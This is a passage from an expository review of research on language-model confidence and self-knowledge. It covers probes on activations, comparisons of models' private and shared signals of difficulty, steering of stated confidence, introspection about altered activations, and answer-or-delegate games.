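The predictors could also read the answers, and judging an answer mostly takes knowledge of the subject. When Xiao and colleagues showed them only the question, pooling still improved accuracy by about two percentage points, apparently because different models find the same questions easy. They also tested a version that saw the question and the chosen letter but not the model's name. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but its AUROC barely changed (0.852 to 0.847), so it could rank answers by how likely they were to be right almost as well without knowing which model gave them.

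### Twenty models and their shared sense of difficulty

The predictors in these studies were trained, but the confidence users see comes from models that may have had no such training. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, to answer yes or no to whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. They wanted to find out whether a model that answered yes did better than one that answered no.

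For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting used Kendall's τ to measure how differences in confidence related to differences in correctness. This correlation is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence makes no difference. The average was 0.037 on trivia questions, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Even these small values mostly reflected differences in ability. A weak model that often says no will tend to be less confident and less accurate than a strong one, without knowing anything about particular questions. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

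They also estimated what τ would be if each model's confidence were just as informative, but about different questions from the other models' confidence. For each model, they kept each confidence paired with its result and shuffled which question each pair belonged to. The shuffled data had a higher τ than the real data, again except on MATH. So the models' confidence carried information about correctness, but it was mostly the same information in every model.

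MATH seemed to be different because some models worked out the problem when asked whether they could solve it. The relationship was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129, and wasn't statistically significant among pairs of reasoning models. Attempting a problem gives a reasoning model information about whether it can solve it, but a user can get the same information by asking it to try. Moran and Whiting were looking for self-assessment without an attempt, as in P(IK).

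In another test, they asked one representative model per benchmark the yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single answers. The table shows each measure's AUROC for predicting the representative model's results.

| Benchmark | Model predicted | Its own confidence | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
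| Trivia | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| Trivia | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific code | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Legal reasoning | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |

The average was better in six of the seven comparisons and about equal in the other. Similarly, other people's results predicted the performance of Nelson and colleagues' students better than the students' own feelings of knowing did. Neither result shows a lack of private information, because averaging many judges cancels out their individual mistakes, so a crowd can outpredict someone who does know something about themselves. The comparisons between pairs of models are stronger evidence against private information, since a model only had to be right about itself more often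 than one other model was. But a single yes or no is a crude measure of confidence and could have hidden a weak private signal.

Signals other than a model's stated confidence also reflect difficulty that models share. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, rewrote competition mathematics problems in seven ways, such as translating them into Chinese or setting them out as a dialogue, and measured how often a model's answers to the different versions disagreed. Problems with more disagreement tended to be ones that a larger share of other models failed in their original form, with a rank correlation of 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on another.

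Much of the correlation remained (0.55 and 0.42) when Bao and colleagues looked only at problems that the model had solved, so it was not just a result of the model failing where others failed. An unstable answer is evidence about the problem even when the model gets it right. It may also be evidence about the model, since a model that solves a problem but whose answers change between versions may have come close to failing it.

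### An outsider that is nearly the same model

Some research had reported privileged access to a model's behaviour, rather than its correctness. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own replies better than a different model trained on the same facts about it. Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage was often limited to simple tasks and didn't consistently carry over to unfamiliar ones.

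Predicting what a model will say is also different from predicting whether it will be true. Binder and colleagues' result is relevant to confidence mainly because it suggests that some information about a model is easier to get from the model itself than from a record of its behavior.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald) questions whether a model that predicts itself well must have access to its own internal state. Models differ in their training data and habits, so a model might predict itself well simply because it is similar to itself. Suppose a model predicts its reply by estimating what a typical reply would be, and its estimate resembles the replies it gives. A near copy would make the same estimate and predict the original just as well, without any access to the original's internal state.

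To separate similarity from privileged access, Song, Hu and Mahowald compared 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were near twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. For each of more than 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave to the two sentences:

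direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They also asked each model about the sentences in eight ways, such as which of the two was better English, and calculated its preference from the probabilities of its two possible replies. If a model can consult its own grammatical knowledge when asked, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

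Song, Hu and Mahowald found that the more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's direct preferences, and that a model had no further advantage in matching its own. They based this analysis on the 294 sentence pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs on which every model agrees can't reveal privileged access. A model's replies also agreed only weakly with its own direct preferences, although both usually picked the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, in which models judged which of two words better continued a text, found no sign of privileged access either.

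The models in these experiments weren't trained to describe themselves, so the results don't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models were. The results do set a useful standard for outside predictors, but a twin may be too strict a test for knowledge of facts. If two models have read the same text and stored nearly the same facts, each could detect its own gaps perfectly, and the other's confidence would still predict its errors almost as well. Testing whether a model's confidence is about itself requires questions that one model can answer and the other can't.

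### The disagreement test

The same problem arises with models that aren't twins. The three that Ashuach and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, succeeded or failed together on about 75% of mathematics questions and 80% of factual ones. If Gemma's activations reveal whether Gemma has stored an answer, they will also usually predict whether Llama has stored it. A probe on Gemma could therefore predict Llama's errors as well as a probe on Llama, even if each model has information specific to itself.

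Ashuach and colleagues gave each model the same questions from three trivia and two mathematics datasets. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each question, before it started to answer. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would be right. They then trained probes on the other models' activations, and on those of a text embedding model, to predict whether the first model would be right.

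On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage in predicting its errors. Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's errors on trivia slightly better than the other models' activations did, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting Llama's and Qwen's errors. Gemma's activations might simply have represented question difficulty better.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't train new probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to treat any sign that the other model was right as a sign that its own target was wrong. On these questions, a model's own probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and trivia dataset, but it had no advantage on mathematics.

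The improvement on trivia was about 5%, but this isn't 5 percentage points of accuracy or 0.05 of AUROC. It is a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score:

share of the gap closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC).

If the best outside probe scored 0.50, for instance, closing 5% of the gap would raise the AUROC to 0.525.

Ashuach and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger model, Qwen3 32B, both as an outside source and as a model to predict. The table shows the difference in AUROC between a model's own probe and the best outside probe on questions where the models disagreed, averaged over layers. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

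| Model predicted | Mintaka (trivia) | TriviaQA (trivia) | HotpotQA (trivia) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The advantage on trivia weakened when the comparison included the larger model. For the three smaller models, it was still positive in all nine cases but significant in only seven. On Mintaka, the probe on Qwen3 32B had no advantage. A more capable outsider might reduce the advantage further.

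The probes also predicted errors on these questions poorly. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported gain of 0.034 was 6.8% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the best outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. When Ashuach and colleagues compared the best layers instead of the average, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA rose to 0.081, but its own probe would still have scored only about 0.56. The clearest evidence in these experiments that a model has information an outsider lacks therefore comes from probes that do little better than guessing on these questions.

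### Does choosing disagreements favour the insider?

Selecting questions on which two models disagree seems to handicap the outside probe. Suppose a probe detects only whether Gemma has stored the answer, and does so perfectly. It will predict Llama's results correctly on about 80% of all the trivia questions. On the questions where Gemma and Llama disagree, it will be wrong every time, because the two models' results are opposite. A real outside probe will contain a weaker version of this signal mixed with information about the question, but the signal will still make its predictions worse on these questions. A signal in Llama's activations about what Llama has stored doesn't have this problem.

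On these questions, Llama's probe benefits from the information about Llama in Llama's activations, while the outside probe is hurt by the information about Gemma in Gemma's activations. The gap therefore exaggerates how much better Llama's probe would do than a neutral outsider. The full test sets have the opposite bias, because there the information about Gemma helps predict Llama's errors. The true advantage probably lies between the two results.

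However, the handicap exists only if Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma. If they held only public information about the question, selecting disagreements would not favour either probe in this way. The selection therefore can't easily explain away the finding that models have some model-side information about factual questions. The mathematics results support this, because Ashuach and colleagues selected disagreements there in the same way and the models' own probes gained nothing.

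They considered a related objection, that disagreements are harder questions and might therefore favour a model's own probe. They replied that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas outside probes got much worse and own probes kept an advantage. That doesn't rule out selection, which would also make outside probes much worse.

A third model would be a fairer outsider. Researchers could select questions on which Llama and Gemma disagree, then compare a probe on Llama with a probe on Qwen, both trained to predict Llama's errors. Qwen's own accuracy wouldn't affect which questions were chosen, so information about it shouldn't systematically help or hurt the Qwen probe.

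A model may have no private signal of its own errors in mathematics because a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which every model can read. When Ashuach and colleagues used the best layers on GSM1K, a set of school word problems, the outside probes beat the smaller models' own by 0.09 to 0.145, though the models disagreed on only a couple of hundred of these questions. There may also be little to find before a model starts work, as with the probes that Cencerrado and colleagues tried on GSM8K. On factual questions, a model's own probe did have an advantage, which was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from retrieving a stored fact.

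### Famous names and known facts

Much of what probes detect in factual questions seems to be how familiar the names are. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to "This text discusses" followed by a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's activations for this text to predict the model's results on the original question. On the three trivia datasets, these probes kept 54%, 75% and 74% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the full questions. The reduced text left out what the question asked, so the probes were detecting something about the people, places and topics in it.

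An obvious predictor would be the fame of the entity a question is about, which an outsider can look up. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured fame by Wikipedia page views. The study took the 100 questions about the most viewed entities and the 100 about the least viewed from a large collection of factual questions. Jeripity Venkata showed eight models a document that contradicted the correct answer, then asked them to reason step by step and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before answering.

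Confidence had a rank correlation of 0.31 with page views, entirely because models tended to give a 5 for famous entities and a 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure entities, confidence was unrelated to page views (−0.005). Confidence was weakly correlated (0.134) with whether the model had answered the question correctly before it saw the misleading document, so earlier correctness accounted for less than 2% of the variation in confidence.

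Models differed in whether their confidence followed fame more closely than knowledge. GPT-4o's confidence correlated 0.31 with page views and 0.21 with having known the fact, and Gemini and Llama models also followed fame more closely. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two correlations were almost equal (0.38 and 0.39), and DeepSeek V3's were also close to each other. But these figures include both groups of entities, and models know more facts about famous entities than obscure ones, so the similar correlations don't show that Claude's confidence was responding to its knowledge rather than to fame.

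The result among obscure entities controls for this better, because their page views were all low. But it also shows less about fame, because the page views varied so little that the ratings could hardly track them, and page views may be a poor measure of how often a name occurred in a model's training data.

The experiment could also have weakened the signal in the model's confidence ratings. Jeripity Venkata asked the model for its confidence while showing it a false document, and in one condition told it to rely only on that document. In that condition, its rating reflected confidence in the document more than in its own knowledge. The ratings were also coarse, and Gemini gave a 5 in 91% of cases.

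The correlation of 0.134 fits with the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on trivia, and both suggest that models have a little information about which particular facts they know. But Jeripity Venkata didn't compare the models with an outside predictor. Some obscure facts are easier to guess than others. For example, a person's occupation is probably easier to guess than a film's director. A model could be more confident on the guessable questions and more often right about them, and anyone reading the questions could also predict that it would do better on those.

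## What internal states reveal about confidence

Probes can predict a model's errors from its activations, and on trivia they do so slightly better from the model's own activations than from another model's. Neither result shows that the model uses the information the probes find. Just as a barometer's needle falls before a storm without causing it, the pattern a probe finds may accompany right answers without affecting what the model writes.

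To test for an effect, researchers change the pattern and see whether the output follows. One method is steering. They choose a direction v in the space of possible activations, such as the average difference between the activations behind confident and unconfident answers, and add a multiple of it to the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

If adding a direction to a model's activations raises its stated confidence and subtracting the direction lowers it, the direction influences stated confidence. Another method, patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Both methods need controls, because a large enough disturbance will change almost any output. They also show only that a signal affects the output, not what the signal represents. A direction that controls confidence could represent how hard the question is for everybody, rather than whether the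 model knows the answer.

### Names the model recognises

Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of evidence. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features became active when a prompt named a film, city, song or football player that the model could recall facts about, and others became active when the model couldn't recall facts about the one named.

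They then steered the chat version of the model. Strengthening the features for unknown names made it refuse questions about people and places it did know. Strengthening the features for known names made it invent facts where it would otherwise have refused. The features came from the base model, and according to *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025), instruction tuning repurposes them for refusals.

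In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them, so the model answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about an invented person. The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he didn't write, probably because his familiar name had suppressed the refusal.

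These experiments are good evidence that a signal inside the model affects whether it claims to know something. But the signal concerns the name, and a model often knows some facts about a person or place and not others. When Tamoyan and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, it knew some facts but not others about 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their collection.

The researchers therefore looked for a signal of whether the model knew an individual fact. They gave the model prompts that named an entity and asked for one of its attributes, such as a film's director, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token, before the model had produced an answer. The probe's AUROC for separating "known" from "forgotten" facts was 0.896 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.903 for the 9-billion-parameter version, but only 0.551 for the smallest model they tested, which had 70 million parameters.

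The paper's labels make this result harder to interpret. It called a fact known if most of the words in the correct answer were among the 500 tokens the model ranked most likely, and forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of the model's vocabulary. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a top-500 ranking suggests the model has some relevant information, but the model could still answer incorrectly. The paper compared the probe's accuracy with a random baseline, which doesn't rule out that the probe had learned which attributes are easy to recall or which names are famous.

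### Recalling something and being right

Activations can also contain information about correctness that the output doesn't reflect. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that this information was concentrated in the answer's tokens. When they drew several answers to a question and used a probe to choose among them, the probe sometimes picked the right one even though the model usually answered incorrectly. However, probes trained on one dataset often failed on others, so Orgad and colleagues doubted that there was a universal signal of truth.

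Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mostly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. One of their examples is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu.

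Researchers blocked a model's attention to the subject's name in each of 12,293 factual prompts made from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured how much its predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than right answers did on average, they called it an associated error. They called the other wrong answers unassociated errors because the model had drawn little on the name, as it might when guessing a city for someone it had never read about.

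They then tested how well existing detection methods separated each type of error from right answers, and trained models to refuse questions that led to one type of error while still answering the questions the models got right. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, except for the refusal rates, which are the paper's headline figures. They used a subject's Wikipedia page views to measure how well known it was.

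| | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share for the least viewed subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share for the most viewed subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC against right answers | – | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusal rate after training | – | 33% | 82% |

The detection methods worked well on errors that came from missing knowledge but often performed close to chance on errors that came from associations. Since the association errors were only 16% of all errors, a detector could miss most of them and still score well overall. They also made up a larger share of the errors about well-known subjects, which are probably the subjects people ask about most.

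Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for depending on the subject's name, so these errors were bound to resemble right answers in that respect. To check for a resemblance that didn't come from this selection, they disrupted the activations for the name and for the last token of the prompt. Both disruptions strongly affected right answers and associated errors, and affected unassociated errors less. The activations for the name were also about equally large for right answers and associated errors, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors.

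The findings suggest that confidence based on recall would fail on a firmly held false belief. Suppose a model's training text repeated the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia so often that the model stored it as it stores true facts. The model would then retrieve "Sydney" the same way it retrieves "Paris" for France. A probe would probably rate the two answers alike, and the model would have no internal reason to be less confident about Sydney. It would correctly detect that it had a stored answer, but the answer would be wrong. People also cannot tell a sincere mistake from knowledge by how it feels.

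In the Chicago error, the model may have stored both Chicago and Honolulu and answered with the stronger association. If so, the right answer is still available for comparison, which could explain how Orgad and colleagues' probes found right answers that the models seldom gave. If a model had stored only the wrong answer, it would have nothing to compare it with, and the correction would have to come from outside the model.

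A calibration test would not reveal the problem either. If Llama could tell only that it was recalling something, it might give 71% confidence to all 3,506 right answers and all 1,406 associated errors. Like the constant forecaster, it would be calibrated on these answers as a group but could not tell which ones were wrong.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model computes the confidence it states, as a number or a phrase, when someone requests a rating or earlier, while answering. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions for choosing a confidence level, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations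 at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow.

Steering at the line break raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but in layers 30 to 35. The same steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This suggests that the model forms something like a rating as soon as the answer ends and retrieves it later.

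Kumaran and colleagues then copied the activations at the line break from a question the model was unsure about into one it was confident about. The model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Copying the activations from another question it was confident about had no such effect. So the line-break activations carried information about confidence, not just about the content of the answer.

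Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the final colon's attention to the question and answer. This changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did, so the model wasn't reassessing the answer at the colon. In a shorter prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. The same block made no difference in the original prompt, perhaps because the information could also travel through the 100-plus tokens in between. They think the model's ratings come mainly, but not only, from stored confidence.

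Their probes could predict correctness and stated confidence from the activations at several tokens where steering and patching had no effect. Someone who had only trained probes might have concluded that the model used the information at all of those tokens.

The stored rating reflected more than the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a "richer" evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

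Gemma's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. The additional information in stated confidence might have included the fame of the people in the question or the style of the answer. It made stated confidence differ from token probabilities, but didn't make it a better guide to correctness.

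The experiment is also not evidence of privileged access. Kumaran and colleagues pasted the model's earlier answer into the prompt and noted that this produces the same activations at the line break as generating the answer would. The result would therefore have been the same if someone else had written that answer, as with P(True).

### Two directions that hardly overlap

A model's stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, which is puzzling if the model computes a rating automatically. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, attribute this to models not using information that is already in their activations. They studied models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 answers to measure how often the model was right, then trained a probe to predict this from its activations.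 After they grouped similar questions, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B.

They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when they asked for a rating without a solution. The standard measure of how closely the directions of two probes, a and b, agree is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For the accuracy and stated-confidence directions, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

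Miao and Ungar conclude that the model keeps "how likely am I to be correct" separate from "how confident do I say I am". The angle between the two probes is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. Two probes at right angles can also give correlated readings if the activations tend to move along both directions together. Miao and Ungar also compared larger sets of directions and found average angles between 76.0° and 79.6°, close to the 79.1° expected by chance. This rules out a large overlap but has the same limitations.

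They got a different result with another method, which compared the average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy. The cosine reached 0.26, indicating some overlap, but fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating and then a solution. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. But because the rating came first, the model had not yet written any reasoning when it stated its confidence.

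The steering results are more convincing. Pushing activations along the stated-confidence direction raised or lowered the confidence that all three models stated. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the model until it stated roughly that number. The table shows the results on the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Average confidence, steered down (α = −0.75) | Not steered | Steered up (α = 0.75) | ECE, not steered | ECE, steered to the probe's target |
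|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Researchers can control what a model says about its confidence without retraining it, by training a probe on its activations to predict whether its answers are right and then steering the model to state the probe's prediction. This doesn't show that the model knew its accuracy all along, because the probe learned from the researchers' record of right and wrong answers and could have been responding largely to the difficulty of the problems. On mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations predicted its errors no better than another model's activations did.

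These results are in some tension with Kumaran and colleagues' work. Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.71, so it must have shared some information with whatever determined its accuracy. The two studies used models of different sizes, and Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model had answered, when there was less to judge. They caution that their findings may not hold for larger models.

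The gap between activations and stated confidence is clearer in Cacioli's small Gemma model. Before any training, its stated confidence was barely better than guessing, while six probes on its activations had AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837. The best probe used activations from a middle layer at the last token of the answer.

### When the report misses a change

Researchers can't easily check a model's reports about its knowledge, because nobody has a complete list of what it has stored. But they can alter its activations and ask it whether anything has changed. Ferrara (2026) did this with eight open models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Some runs were shams, in which Ferrara altered nothing but asked the same question, so that a model that always claimed to notice a change would score no better than guessing.

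The models all scored near chance when asked whether their activations had been altered. Over 11,216 matched pairs of altered and sham runs, most of them from Qwen2.5 7B, their yes-or-no reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007. The activations did contain the information, since a probe at the altered layer detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B, and probes at later layers made no mistakes on the 48 held-out examples. A version of Qwen that Ferrara trained to report such changes got all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs right, so the test could detect the ability.

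In every run with a usable answer, ordinary Qwen2.5 7B said that nothing had changed. But its confidence in that answer averaged 0.858 in the sham (unaltered) runs and 0.620 in the altered ones. Its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.500 for the answer itself. The confidence in a single response can therefore contain information that is missing from the answer.

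The 0.647 figure needs some caution because it is the largest of eight estimates and Ferrara didn't correct for having looked at all eight. The next largest, for GLM-4 9B, was 0.587. Ferrara also compared the altered runs only with unaltered ones, so the result doesn't show that Qwen's confidence responded to the particular change. Any disturbance might have made the model less sure of whatever it was saying, without the model noticing the disturbance. Ferrara found that most of the models claimed to notice a change more often after a random disturbance than after the intended one.

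In a different task, models did report changes to their activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* added a direction representing a concept to the activations at one of ten positions in the text, then asked the model which position had been altered, if any. On average, three models named the right position between 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The study also identified a few dozen attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that affected whether the model reported a change. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from an unaltered run made the model more likely to report no change.

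That is causal evidence that a change inside a model can lead it to report the change, which Ferrara's models apparently couldn't do, or didn't. The task was easier in some ways, since the researchers chose the layer and strength of alteration that made the model most accurate and kept only the 300 concepts it located best. Adding random directions of the same size didn't work. Models may be able to report some meaningful changes to their activations but not changes in general, and neither study tested whether they notice that a fact is missing.

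### Signs of error before the answer

When a model works through a problem in writing, a probe has more information than it would from the question alone. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin used a probe on the model's activations to select answers to a set of synthetic logic questions. Of the 70% of answers the probe rated highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when the same share was selected by surface features such as the length of the text and the probabilities of its tokens.

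This probe read everything up to the line on which the model gives its final answer. In a check on 510 of the questions, 56% of the usable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. So the improvement comes mostly from judging finished reasoning. That helps in deciding which answers to trust, but it doesn't show that the model could predict its success.

Kirin therefore ran another test using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Much of this lead came from question difficulty. On a new set of 1,164 harder questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, while token probabilities combined with facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, had 0.681. Adding the probe to that combination raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the improvement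 could have been due to chance.

To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, which a measure of question difficulty could not do because it would score both answers the same. However, a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75% of pairs. The wrong answers usually reached a conclusion sooner, and both methods seem to have picked up on this. The probe therefore detected more than question difficulty, but the same information was available in the text.

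Kirin also tried to use the signal to improve the answers by steering the model, choosing the steering directions in seven ways. None consistently made the model more accurate. The tests were small, and the directions came from earlier probes, not the one that read the first 48 tokens, so the model may still use the signal.

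## Do models act on their confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence a model stated by steering its activations. But a model can state a sensible percentage without using it for anything, for instance by imitating how people hedge. Imitation helps less when the model must choose between answering a question and passing it to someone else, and its score depends on choosing well. Its choices then show whether information about its chances of answering correctly affects what it does.

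Animals can't report their confidence in words, so psychologists study their choices instead. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes two kinds of experiment. In one, an animal does a perception or memory task of varying difficulty and can decline the trials it is unsure about. The other tests whether an animal prepares for future needs, for example by picking a tool or storing food, which takes some forecast of its own behaviour. Choices can still depend on outside cues, because an animal could learn to decline whenever two shapes look alike.

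### Answer or delegate

Ackerman turned both kinds of experiment into games for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate try to get as many questions right as they can between them. Ackerman first recorded each model's answers on a baseline test. The game's prompt then included 50 earlier questions with the model's answers and the teammate's results, but it usually left out which of the model's answers were right. For each new question, the model could answer or delegate. If the teammate gets 40% of questions right, the model should answer those where its own chance of being right is above 40% and delegate the rest.

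The questions came from GPQA, which is multiple-choice, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on a range of topics. Because the formats differ, Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

To separate self-knowledge from how hard a question looks, Ackerman calculated the partial correlation between the model's choice and whether it had answered correctly at baseline. A partial correlation is the correlation left after adjusting for other factors, which here were the question's subject, its length, the type of answer, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for GPQA, human ratings of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also adjusted for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

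Many of the 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, chose better than these cues could explain. But the largest partial correlation was 0.3, so correctness accounted for at most 9% of the variation in choices that the cues left unexplained. Few models showed the effect on all four question sets. Newer models did better, so models released since August 2025 might do better still.

Whether an answer was right is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be unsure and lucky. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline probabilities over the answer options,

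H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The choices therefore followed the model's earlier uncertainty more closely than they followed its earlier mistakes.

This could happen without any self-assessment. In the ordinary game, the model outputs either an answer or a token that means "delegate". When one answer is strong, it is more likely than the delegate token, but when four answers are about equally weak, the delegate token can be the most likely output. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect shrank but remained in most of the retested models.

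Models' decisions to delegate were also better evidence than their confidence ratings. When Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their ratings followed surface cues more closely than their delegation did and, in most cases, followed baseline entropy less closely. In a simpler game without a teammate, models could either pass or answer, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Their choices in that game depended more on how hard they thought the question would be for people than their delegation did.

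The signal did little to improve the models' scores. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team was more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most other teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done alone.

Some of this was bias towards one option. OpenAI's models leaned significantly towards answering in 15 of 16 comparisons, while Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. Grok 3 delegated one question about the video game Terraria to a teammate that had got 5 of 50 questions right, even though it mentioned the date it would have given. It had given the same date at baseline, with an average token probability of 0.74. Another problem was that nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better baseline performance. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number,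 though they did better than average on those questions.

Ackerman warns that the controls may have missed some surface cues, and that developers may have trained some models to know which types of question they are bad at. Such training is less likely to be the full explanation, because models from several companies succeeded, even on obscure facts that developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. I worry more about the missed cues, because the controls measure how hard a question looks or how hard it is for people, and Moran and Whiting found that language models share their own sense of difficulty. Ackerman tested all the models on the same question sets, so a stricter control would have adjusted for how many of the other models got each question right.

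### Facts and reasoning

People can often tell immediately whether they know a fact, but they may have to start solving a reasoning problem to find out whether they can. Ackerman's interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, seemed to find the opposite in language models. Choosing which questions to answer improved accuracy for eight of 11 models on GPQA, which tests reasoning, but for only two on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

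But GPQA was also the multiple-choice test. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given options, and the reasoning questions became harder to judge without them. Scores also fell because GPT-4o answered too often, Claude 3 Haiku delegated too often, and DeepSeek's model changed too many right answers to wrong ones between the baseline and the game. A measure that compared each choice with the baseline result, and so left out changed answers, showed significant self-assessment in most models on all four sets.

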